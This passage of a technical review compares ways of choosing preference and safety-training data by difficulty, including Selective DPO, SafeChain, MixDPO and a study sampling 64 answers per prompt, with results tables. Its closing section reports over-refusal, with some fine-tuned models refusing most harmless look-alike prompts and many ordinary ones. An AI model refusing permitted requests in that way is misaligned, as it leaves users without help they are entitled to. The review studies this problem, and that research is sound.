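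Forgetting could also explain the decline. When pairs are sorted by difficulty, a model trains on easy pairs first and then only on difficult ones, so it might lose what it learned from the easy pairs. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues filled part of every batch with pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset and kept the rest in sorted order. This did no better than pure sorting, so a sudden switch from easy to difficult pairs does not account for the decline.

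Finally, a badly chosen learning rate might have caused the decline by making the updates too large or too small for the difficult pairs. This is unlikely, because raising or lowering the rate neither reduced nor delayed the decline.

### Larger models and more difficult data

These checks rule out some rival explanations but don't test capacity. To test it, Gao and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model ten times on the Argilla pairs, from easy to difficult, and fitted a parabola to the win rates measured during training. The parabola's peak, which marks the share of the data at which the model did best, was at 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

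This is the strongest evidence for the capacity argument, because all three models trained on the same dataset with the same labels. If the difficult pairs were simply bad, the best share should not depend on model size. But larger models might also tolerate bad labels better, which would produce the same trend. The exact percentages depend on fitting a parabola, which can show a peak where the win rates only level off. The experiment also covers only one family of models and one dataset.

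Even the 14B model did best without the most difficult fifth of the data. Perhaps the pairs between 64% and 81% in the difficulty ranking are mostly ones that only a larger model can learn from, while the last fifth contains many that no model should learn from. The experiment cannot separate these two groups.

If difficulty depends on the model, each model should also do best with its own ranking. Gao and colleagues trained a 7B model on pairs in the order of difficulty found with a 3B model. The 7B model improved, but slightly less than with an order found using models of its own size. Pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one too, so much of the ranking carries over.

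### Selective DPO

Selective DPO puts this into practice. A developer trains the six reference models, ranks all pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest portion and trains on it from easy to difficult. For UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues kept half of the pairs. Using less data in the final training doesn't reduce total compute, because the six reference models each train on half of the dataset, which adds up to three full passes before the final training begins. Qi and colleagues follow the opposite rule and keep the pairs with small implicit reward gaps, many of which Selective DPO would discard.

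The table shows the results on UltraFeedback in per cent. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard, another benchmark of general prompts, compares each model's answers with those of an earlier version of GPT-4. WPO, a variant of DPO that weights the pairs differently, was the strongest competing method on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
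|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | WPO | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO improves on DPO by 9–16%, meaning percentage points in the raw win rate. Correcting for length reduces the gain from about 16 points to 12 for Mistral and from about 10 to 7 for Llama 3. They acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, so part of the raw gain reflects the judge's preference for length.

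They also chose the 50% cut-off after seeing how the models did on the AlpacaEval prompts, which probably inflates the method's score on that benchmark. The gains of about 7 and 8 points on Arena-Hard are harder to explain this way. The DPO scores come from an earlier paper by another group, so some of the difference may come from training details other than the choice of pairs.

Removing difficult pairs also changes the mix of subjects. On the school mathematics questions of GSM8K, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after standard DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues explain that the filter removes many mathematical prompts because they are often difficult, and that the model often found the right answer but gave it in a conversational style that the automatic marking did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%.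 The other three models scored between 1 and 6 points lower after Selective DPO than after standard DPO. A filter that does well on a test of general chat may therefore remove examples that another skill depends on.

Safety could be one of those skills, but none of these benchmarks tests it. The experiments measure how much a judge likes answers to ordinary instructions, and they use only DPO, not reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is also unclear what it would mean for a plainly harmful request to exceed a model's capacity, since any chat model can write "I can't help with that". The capacity argument applies more naturally to requests where the right answer depends on the user's purpose or on specialist knowledge.

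### Difficult prompts in self-play

The evidence so far concerns pairs from existing datasets, where difficulty and wrong labels are hard to separate. In self-play preference optimisation, the model produces both answers and a reward model picks the better one, so training doesn't rely on fixed human labels, although the reward model can still make mistakes. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025), another version of the self-play study mentioned earlier, tests whether difficult prompts are still less useful in this setting.

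They again treated an UltraFeedback prompt as difficult if ten sampled answers had a low average reward. Two reward models trained on different data gave similar rankings, with a rank correlation of about 0.72. To build the training pairs, they sampled five answers per prompt and used the one with the highest reward as chosen and the lowest as rejected. They then trained with DPO either on the most difficult quarter of the prompts or on an equal number from the other three quarters. They drew the easier prompts three times, and the table shows the average of the three runs. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

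| Starting model | Before training | Most difficult quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Training on difficult prompts improved all three models, but it improved Tulu and Mistral less than training on easier prompts did. The difference for Tulu was much larger in raw win rate, 18.8% with difficult prompts against 32.1% with easier ones, but the model trained on easier prompts also wrote answers about 40% longer.

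For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference almost disappeared. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model with enough capacity can handle difficult prompts. "Capacity" cannot mean size here, because Tulu is also a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the two differ only in their training after pretraining. The threshold for "too difficult" therefore seems to depend on what a model can currently do, and it could move during training. If so, a fixed list of difficult examples is less useful. This idea is broader than the one Gao and colleagues tested with models of different sizes.

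Difficult prompts might also fail to help because all five sampled answers are poor, so even the chosen answer is poor. Xiao and colleagues tried to get better chosen answers for the most difficult prompts by sampling 20 answers instead of five, or by taking the chosen answers from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Neither method raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate above the 34.4% it reached when trained on all prompts with five samples each. For the most difficult 20% of prompts, sampling 20 answers gave a rate of 33.6%, and using the larger model's answers gave 34.4%. Using the larger model's answers for the most difficult 40% lowered the rate to 26.1%. Training on prompts in order from easy to difficult did not help either, with a rate of 33.8%.

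The paper takes these failures to rule out poor chosen answers as the cause, which goes a little too far. Answers from a 70B model are better, but they are also unlike anything Tulu would write, and this mismatch could cancel the benefit of their quality. Picking the best of 20 avoids the mismatch, but it may not raise the quality much if the model rarely produces a good answer.

Removing the most difficult prompts was the remedy that worked. Without the most difficult 30%, Tulu's length-controlled win rate rose from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing 30% at random lowered it to 33.5%. Mistral did best without the most difficult half, rising from 29.2% to 31.0%. Removing more prompts than this made both models worse again. With two other reward models, removing the most difficult prompts also raised Tulu's win rate by 2 to 3 points. On Arena-Hard, each model gained only about half a point over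 training on the full set. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 to choose how much to remove, so the Arena-Hard results may better indicate what a developer could expect elsewhere.

These gains are far smaller than those of Selective DPO. This may be because the self-play method filters prompts while Selective DPO filters answer pairs, and a difficult prompt can still yield one clearly good and one clearly bad answer. Another possible explanation is that much of Selective DPO's gain comes from removing pairs with bad labels, a problem self-play avoids by scoring new answers.

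### Dissimilar answers and label errors

An earlier paper, *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), gives label errors as the main reason to prefer easy pairs. Its method chooses which pairs of answers to send to human annotators, so it needs a measure of difficulty that works before anyone has labelled the pair. It averages each answer's final hidden states, without the prompt, and compares the two averages by cosine similarity. A pair is hard if the answers are very similar and easy if they are very different.

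The researchers expected that pairs of similar answers could teach a model finer distinctions, but that annotators would be more likely to label them wrongly. To see which effect is stronger, they took a dataset from Anthropic, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and sorted its pairs by similarity. They trained three models of up to 7 billion parameters on the more similar half, the less similar half or a random half. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training.

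On the harmlessness part of the dataset, Llama 2 7B won 72% of comparisons after training on dissimilar pairs, 67% after training on random pairs and 66% after training on similar pairs. Dissimilar pairs gave the highest win rate for all three models on both parts of the dataset. Because it tests harmlessness, this is the only one of these preference studies that relates directly to safety, though it measures which answers were preferred rather than how many were unsafe.

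The differences are less certain than they look. Each win rate is based on 100 prompts, and the paper gives a margin of error of 0.0074, or less than one percentage point. But its standard errors of 0.042 to 0.045 imply a 90% margin of about 0.07, so the reported figure seems to have an extra zero. The dissimilar pairs never lead the random or similar pairs by as much as 7 percentage points. All six comparisons favor the dissimilar pairs, which is some evidence of a real difference, but no single comparison is convincing.

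In a separate test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took Reddit posts with three replies each and chose one pair of replies per post. They measured the margin by which the trained model separated good answers from bad ones in test data. The most similar replies again gave the weakest results. The best results came from a method that groups the replies into two clusters and takes the most typical reply from each. For Llama 2, the average margin was 3.65 with this method, 3.28 with the most dissimilar replies, 3.18 with random ones and 2.85 with the most similar.

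One test of why dissimilar pairs worked better used GPT-4 to relabel samples of 200 pairs from the Anthropic data. Its labels matched the originals most often when the answers were dissimilar and least often when they were similar. This supports the explanation that similar pairs are mislabeled more often, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 itself made more mistakes on similar pairs.

A developer who believes that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity should drop them for a small model and bring them back for a larger one. If the problem is label errors, it is better to have several careful annotators check the difficult pairs, because a correct label on a close pair might be more useful than another easy pair. Both causes probably contribute. The larger models in the Qwen experiment give some support to the capacity explanation, and the mislabelled pairs at the top of the ranking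 support the label-error explanation.

### Keeping only prompts with five safe answers

The clearest example of filtering out difficult prompts in safety training is *SafeChain*, a dataset for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Fengqing Jiang and colleagues built it from 50,000 prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection. A quarter of these were plainly harmful, a quarter were harmful but disguised, and the other half were harmless prompts in the same two styles. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote five responses to each prompt. Jiang and colleagues kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard judged all five safe, and then picked one of the five at random as the reference response.

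The rule is so strict that a prompt has only a 59% chance of passing if the model responds unsafely one time in ten, and a 33% chance if it does so one time in five. The final dataset has 40,000 prompts. It keeps 69% of the plainly harmful prompts, 74% of the disguised harmful ones and 88% of the harmless ones. The round total suggests that Jiang and colleagues also trimmed the dataset to size, so these may not be the exact pass rates, but the filter evidently removed harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

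*SafeChain* gives no explicit reason for requiring five safe responses out of five. However, Jiang and colleagues do justify a similar metric in the paper, which counts a prompt as safe only if every sampled response is safe. They say it is critical in safety evaluation to ensure that no harmful information gets through. The same caution would explain the filter. Requiring five safe responses also offers some protection against errors by the judge, which agreed with human labels in 88.2% of cases in their tests. Neither reason concerns the model's capacity. Their stated aim for the dataset was to make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning, which is why they used responses with a chain of thought.

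The filter also measures difficulty for the 70B model, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the dataset to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Before this training, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 50.4% of a sample of disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 32.8% for the 70B model. The smaller models therefore probably still got many of the filtered prompts wrong. *SafeChain* gives them demonstrations from a more reliable model, and it may contain many prompts that are difficult in the sense relevant to DataRx.

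Training on *SafeChain* made the smaller models moderately safer. On StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 63.6% to 46.6% for the 7B model and from 53.4% to 37.7% for the 8B model. Jiang and colleagues also trained both models on the same prompts with safe responses from GPT-3.5, which contain no chain of thought. This lowered the rates to 4.8% and 1.9% but damaged the models' reasoning. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, compared with 39.6% after training on the *SafeChain* responses.

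The prompts were identical in both datasets, so the responses caused all of these large differences in safety and reasoning. The effect of the filter is unknown because Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on safe responses, written in the same style, to either the prompts that the filter removed or an unfiltered sample of prompts.

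## The case that difficulty alone does not decide

Gao and colleagues improved several models by dropping the preference pairs that other trained models rank wrongly or can barely rank. Qi and colleagues report gains from keeping pairs much like these. Both results can be correct if something other than difficulty produces them. Difficult pairs tend to differ from easy ones in the quality of their answers and the reliability of their labels, and how much either difference matters depends on the training method.

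### How DPO weights a pair

Let $m$ be the implicit reward gap of a pair, meaning the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is

$$-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m \;=\; -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log p(a) - \nabla \log p(b)\big]$$

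The reference model is frozen, so its terms have zero gradient. Training moves against the gradient, which makes the chosen answer $a$ more probable and the rejected answer $b$ less probable, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ sets how strongly. The weight is 0.12 when the gap $m$ is 2 and 0.88 when it is −2, so a pair that the model firmly ranks in the wrong order has about seven times the weight of one it firmly ranks correctly.

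This can be read as a reason to prefer difficult pairs. The model has little left to learn from a pair with a gap of 2, so training on thousands of them spends money on small updates. But the weight depends only on whether the model agrees with the label, which may be wrong. If a judge marked the worse answer as chosen, a good model will have a negative gap on that pair, and DPO will push hard to make it agree with the mistake.

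The weight is also only one part of the gradient. When two answers share most of their words, the two terms in the brackets largely cancel, and the update can be small even though the weight is large.

### Keeping the smallest implicit gaps

Qi and colleagues take the first reading. They argue that pairs with small gaps give larger gradients. They also argue that these pairs give more information, because the model is least certain about the judge's preference when the gap is zero. They say the weight peaks at a gap of zero, which is true only if no gap is negative, and they call negative gaps undesirable because such gaps indicate a reversed preference. But their method ranks pairs by the signed gap and keeps the lowest tenth, so it selects any pairs with negative gaps first.

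The gradient argument has another weakness. The gaps come from a separate Llama 3 model. In the model that Qi and colleagues train, every pair starts with a gap of zero and a weight of 0.50, so the selection can work as described only if the separate model's gaps predict those that the trained model will have later in training.

They tested the method on one dataset of human preferences, SHP, and three with automatically generated preferences. On each dataset they trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter chat model with DPO. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench (the percentage of test pairs where it scores the better answer higher) and the chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, also as a percentage.

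| Dataset | Reward model, lowest-gap 10% | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs | Chat model, lowest-gap 10% | Chat model, random 10% | Chat model, all pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHP | 70.56 | 68.82 | 70.08 | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 75.88 | 71.89 | 78.12 | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.27 | 70.18 | 73.91 | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 75.24 | 73.92 | 75.62 | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

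The lowest-gap tenth beat a random tenth every time, but the full dataset gave the better reward model in three of the four cases. Qi and colleagues write that their subset surpassed full training in over 67.5% of cases, but counting every category and total in their reward-model results gives 11 of 20, or 55%. For chat models, the lowest-gap tenth matched or beat the full dataset, but its lead over the random tenth was only about one point. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, so part of the gain over the full dataset there came from training on less data.

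The totals combine opposite effects on safety and reasoning. On all four datasets, reward models trained on the lowest-gap pairs did better in the safety category and worse in the reasoning category than those trained on all pairs. On Skywork, safety accuracy rose from 80.14% to 84.46%, while reasoning accuracy fell from 83.50% to 61.38%. Safety accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two given answers correctly, so the gain does not show that a chat model trained on these pairs would refuse more harmful requests.

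One check suggests that the bottom of the ranking contains bad pairs. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% reached 62.83% accuracy, well below the 68.82% from a random tenth. Training on the lowest 10% raised accuracy to 70.56%, and the lowest 15% gave the best result, 71.06%. The lowest 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that worked well, so a shortage of data is probably not the cause. Reversed labels would explain the low accuracy, since they tend to produce negative gaps.

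Length explains some of the benefit, but not most of it. The selected Skywork answers were somewhat longer than average. A reward model trained on the longest tenth of the pairs reached 73.02%, and its gain over the random result was about a quarter of the gain from training on the lowest-gap pairs.

Qi and colleagues did not include a subset with the largest implicit gaps, the opposite of their own. The closest comparison is a baseline they attribute to Gao and colleagues. For chat models, its length-controlled win rate was no better than that of random selection on any dataset. However, Qi and colleagues describe that baseline as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas Selective DPO ranks pairs by validation loss. They also kept only a tenth of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues kept half or more.

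### A judge's gap and the model's gap

A reward gap can also come from outside the model. A judge or a separate reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores is the explicit gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, point out that explicit and implicit gaps often give contradictory assessments of the same data. They propose a measure, alignment potential, based on how far the model's current implicit gap is from the explicit gap it should reach.

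Suppose a judge rates a refusal of the parcel request 9 out of 10 and the hairdryer instructions 2, and the model slightly prefers the instructions. The pair is easy by its explicit gap and difficult by its implicit gap, and the model can learn a lot from it. Now suppose both answers are refusals, rated 9.0 and 8.8, and the model has no preference. This pair is difficult by both measures, but the model can learn little from it. A rule that keeps pairs with small implicit gaps may select both, while a rule that keeps pairs with large explicit gaps selects only the first. Studies may therefore disagree partly because they use different gaps.

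Explicit gaps also help estimate how often labels are wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true rewards of two answers differ by $d$, the judge picks the worse one with probability $\sigma(-d)$. This is 12% for a difference of 2 and 45% for a difference of 0.2, so labels on close pairs are often reversed even when the judge follows the model exactly. Lin and colleagues also start from Bradley–Terry in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, and show that pairs with larger and more consistent reward differences bring the loss measured on a sample closer to its expected value. In tests on three open models, selecting such pairs improved reward models and the chat models aligned with them, and the result also held for DPO.

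*Less is More* (2025) favours large gaps for a similar reason, and combines external and implicit gaps into one estimate to reduce the effect of errors in any single reward model. Gao and colleagues' results also point to label errors, since difficult pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled examples, than on the cleaner Argilla data.

Two answers can also differ greatly when the explicit gap between them is small. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers prompts with several requirements, such as a word limit and a required tone. If one answer meets the first three of six requirements and another meets the last three, their total scores are equal, yet they differ on every requirement. If one answer meets four and the other meets three, the first is preferred, but training on the pair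 also teaches the model to ignore any requirement that only the second met.

The remedy is to rewrite the prompt. If the chosen answer breaks a limit of 200 words, the new prompt asks for at least 200 words, so the chosen answer meets every requirement. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the average score on SysBench, a test of following system instructions, from 62.53% with ordinary DPO to 67.12%. The method also changes the loss and uses pairs that tie on total score, so cleaner labels may not account for the whole gain. Even so, it makes good use of answers that a filter on total scores would discard.

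*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) combines the reward gap with a measure of how different the answers are overall. Its ideal pair has a large reward gap and few other differences, such as two answers in the same style, one correct and one wrong. A model trained on such a pair has little to learn except what made the better answer better. If the correct answer is also formal and the wrong one is full of emoji, the model may learn to avoid emoji. This complicates the advice from *REAL*, described earlier, to prefer dissimilar answers. Dissimilar answers may be easier to label correctly, but they also differ in more ways that don't matter.

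### How wide the gap should be

Developers who sample several answers per prompt often pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which gives the widest possible gap. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether the widest gap is best. They sampled many answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and marked seven positions in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. Seven positions give 21 possible kinds of pair, and they compared all of them on four models.

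Pairs with a wide but not extreme gap worked best. One such pairing reached a win rate of 48.18%, compared with 34.63% for a pairing with a small gap. Models trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers seemed to overfit. Taking the rejected answer from about two standard deviations below the mean score worked better. A likely reason is that the worst of many answers is often broken in some obvious way, so a model can learn to avoid it without learning much about quality. This problem grows as developers sample more answers, because the worst one gets worse.

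DPO can work even when the chosen answers are not very good. The RLHF Book slide deck *from research to practice* describes an experiment on a model that scored 76.0% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model lowered the score to 70.3%, and fine-tuning on answers from a 1-billion-parameter model lowered it to 46.4%. DPO on pairs made from the two sets of answers instead raised it to 81.5%. The model got worse by imitating either set but improved by learning from the difference between them. An easy pair may therefore help even if its chosen answer is no better than the model's own.

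### Removing label errors with an oracle

Wide reward gaps, reliable labels and good answers tend to occur together in real datasets. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a study on the ICLR 2026 conference site, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from these confounding factors. They define difficulty as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and they assume access to an oracle reward model, whose scores they treat as the truth. They can then sort pairs by the actual gap instead of an error-prone estimate.

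They compared easier and harder pairs for reward model training, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially for smaller starting models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on only the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the resources.

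This is strong evidence that label errors alone do not explain the advantage of easy pairs, since an oracle does not make such errors. The larger benefit for smaller models also fits the argument that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. But even with an oracle, a pair with a wide gap will usually have a better chosen answer, a worse rejected answer or both. To separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen answer's quality, a study would need pairs whose chosen answers are equally good but whose rejected answers vary in quality.

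The result also does not directly contradict Qi and colleagues. Wibisono and colleagues sort pairs by how different the answers really are, while Qi and colleagues sort them by how clearly a trained model tells them apart. A pair can be easy in the first sense and difficult in the second, as with the parcel refusal and the hairdryer instructions.

### The training method changes the answer

*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm used with a separate reward model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPO reached a higher average reward with 20,000 easy pairs (1.907) than with all 80,000 pairs (1.859), and it did worse on the difficult pairs than on the easy ones. PPO did best with the full set. At this stage PPO uses only the prompts and generates its own answers, so it never trains on the pairs of similar answers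 that make DPO perform worse.

With GRPO, a prompt is useful only if its sampled answers get different rewards. If they all succeed or all fail, no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers per prompt. If the model solves a prompt half the time, all eight answers get the same reward in less than 1% of groups. This happens in about 43% of groups if the model solves the prompt a tenth of the time, and in every group if it never solves it.

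*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that hard examples worked best for GRPO because the model kept getting mixed results on them for longer, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, while it soon solved the easy ones every time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that questions of medium difficulty were best for training three mathematical models. Training on these questions raised the average score by 0.5 to 1 point over the full dataset, while training on the hardest questions lowered it by 1 to 11 points. The findings differ on the hardest group, but in both papers an example is useful when it produces mixed results, so a difficult question helps if the model sometimes solves it.

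This may also explain why Wibisono and colleagues found easier pairs better even for GRPO. Their easy examples have answers with very different rewards, and GRPO needs that variation. A mathematical question can be hard, in the sense that the model usually fails it, and still provide this variation, for example when the model gives one correct answer and seven wrong ones.

### Another loss for close pairs

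Pang and colleagues keep the difficult pairs but change how the model trains on them. They first confirmed that pairs with similar ratings are a problem for DPO. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each sample. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the difference got smaller. The samples were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the drop.

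Their explanation is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both answers less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less probable. Suppose training cuts the chosen answer's probability to 37% of its earlier value and the rejected answer's to 5%. The log-probabilities fall by about 1 and 3, so the gap grows and the loss falls. Close pairs are more at risk because their answers often share words, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of much of the chosen one.

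Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it raises the chosen answer's probability directly and does not use the rejected one. MixDPO, the method Pang and colleagues propose, sorts the pairs from easy to difficult. It trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then fine-tunes on the chosen answers of the rest. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs fall below that threshold.

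For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.37% with DPO, 8.85% with Selective DPO and 14.42% with MixDPO. For Mistral-7B, it was 5.14% with DPO and 7.67% with MixDPO. Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across three benchmarks, but on Arena-Hard the Llama model did worse with MixDPO (16.6%) than with DPO (20.4%). Their Selective DPO baseline may also be weak, since it scored 3.25% in a separate test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where ordinary DPO scored 19.53%.

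A more direct comparison varied only the final stage of training. After DPO on the easy pairs, training either stopped, continued with DPO on the difficult pairs, or switched to supervised fine-tuning on the difficult pairs' chosen answers. Fine-tuning clearly improved the length-controlled win rate and did not greatly change the raw one. But the experiment did not test fine-tuning on the chosen answers of an equal number of easy pairs, so the gain might come from any short stage of supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because such a stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long answers, an effect that Pang and colleagues report.

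The benefit also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-controlled win rate from 14.42% to 6.48%. At 1.5, where about half of the pairs went to supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 3.80%, almost the same as before any preference training. Too much fine-tuning at the end may undo what the model learned from DPO. The quality of the chosen answers also matters, and the rating difference doesn't measure it, since a difference of 0.2 could separate two excellent answers or two poor ones. Imitating poor answers can make a model worse even when comparing them would help, as in the GSM8K experiment with weak Llama answers.

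### Difficult prompts and close answers

Most of these studies rank pairs along a single scale, so a hard prompt and a simple prompt can rank close together if each has one clearly better answer. *2D-Curri-DPO* (Li and Zhang, 2025) scores prompts and pairs separately. For each prompt, it samples ten answers from the starting model and measures each answer's perplexity, which is low for text that is predictable to a separate language model. The more the ten perplexities vary, the more complex the prompt is rated. This measure is rough, because an easy, open-ended request for a story could also produce varied answers. For pairs, it uses the difference between the scores a judge gives the two answers.

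They divide each scale into thirds, which gives a grid of nine cells, and train on one cell at a time. The order can put all simple prompts first, put all clear pairs first, or increase both kinds of difficulty together. The last option worked best. On MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, a version of Zephyr-7B scored 7.08 with ordinary DPO, 7.25 with a curriculum based only on prompts, 7.45 with one based only on pairs, and 7.71 with one based on both. Training on the same pairs in random order gave 6.91.

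These results need independent confirmation. The preprint gives two incompatible descriptions of its complexity measure, as the variation in perplexity and as a consensus among several models, and it labels its separate reasoning scores "hypothesized". The curricula also update DPO's reference model during training, which resets every implicit gap to zero and therefore every pair's weight to 0.50. When Li and Zhang kept the reference model fixed, the score fell from 7.71 to 7.40, slightly more than it fell when they ignored prompt complexity.

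## Whether difficult examples teach judgement or blanket refusal

A fall in the attack success rate may mean that a model has become better at recognising harmful requests, or only that it refuses more often. Suppose one user wants to open a neighbour's parcel and reseal it without her noticing, while another has the neighbour's permission to open it and check for damage. A model should refuse the first user and help the second, but one that refuses every question about opening other people's parcels will refuse both. It will still have the same attack success rate as a model with good judgement, because that measure counts only harmful prompts.

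Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, using harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. XSTest, a common benchmark, contains 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe prompts that contrast with them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports refusals on the two sets separately. If difficult examples teach judgement, training on them should reduce unsafe answers without adding many refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful.

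### Measuring difficulty with 64 answers per prompt

Few studies of selection by difficulty report both measures. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, published in May 2026, Gupta, Shah and Zhang do so with a finer measure of difficulty than a single answer can give. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, most of them disguised, for example as role-play. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had three safety classifiers label every answer. An answer counts as harmful if at least two of the three classifiers say so. The harmful rate of a prompt is

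$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{number of harmful answers}}{64}$$

so a prompt that draws 16 harmful answers has a rate of 0.25.

Gupta and colleagues kept a prompt only if its harmful rate was strictly between 0 and 1. They dropped 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts because the model never answered them harmfully, so it had shown no failure to correct. They dropped another 5 because every answer was harmful, and the method needs a safe answer from the model itself to use as the reference response. For each of the remaining 2,388 prompts, they picked one of the model's safe answers at random as the reference.

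Most of these are only mildly difficult. The harmful rate was below 5% for 31% of them and reached 60% for only a tenth. The hardest half starts at a rate of about 9.4%, or 6 harmful answers out of 64, so the model answers some "hard" prompts safely about nine times out of ten. A test that samples one answer per prompt would usually classify those prompts as easy.

### The hardest half against a random half

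Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the hardest half of this pool and, separately, on a random half of the same size. Prompts that appear in both halves have the same reference response in each. They then repeated both runs with a harmless look-alike after every harmful prompt. The look-alikes also came from WildJailbreak, and the model's own helpful answers served as reference responses.

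This tests the effect of difficulty because it includes a random half, which shows what a developer would get from the same pool without sorting it. Comparing the hardest half only with the starting model would show that safety training works, but examples at any level of difficulty might produce that result. DataRx compared hard prompts with easy ones without including a random half.

The test has limits, however. About half of the random prompts also belong to the hardest half, which makes any difference between the two sets smaller. The pool contained only prompts that caused at least one failure, so the experiment doesn't show how useful the 2,607 excluded prompts would have been. The hardest half was also ordered from most to least difficult, while the random half was in random order, so the two sets differ in training order as well as in which prompts they contain.

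The table gives the results in per cent for the 8B model and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which went through the same procedure. The attack success rates and the look-alikes are from WildJailbreak, and the ordinary harmless prompts are from another dataset, WildGuardMix.

| Starting model | Training data | Attack success rate | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
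|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B | None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| 8B | Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| 8B | Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| 8B | Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| 8B | Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| 3B | None | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| 3B | Hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| 3B | Random half | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| 3B | Hardest half and look-alikes | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
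| 3B | Random half and look-alikes | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

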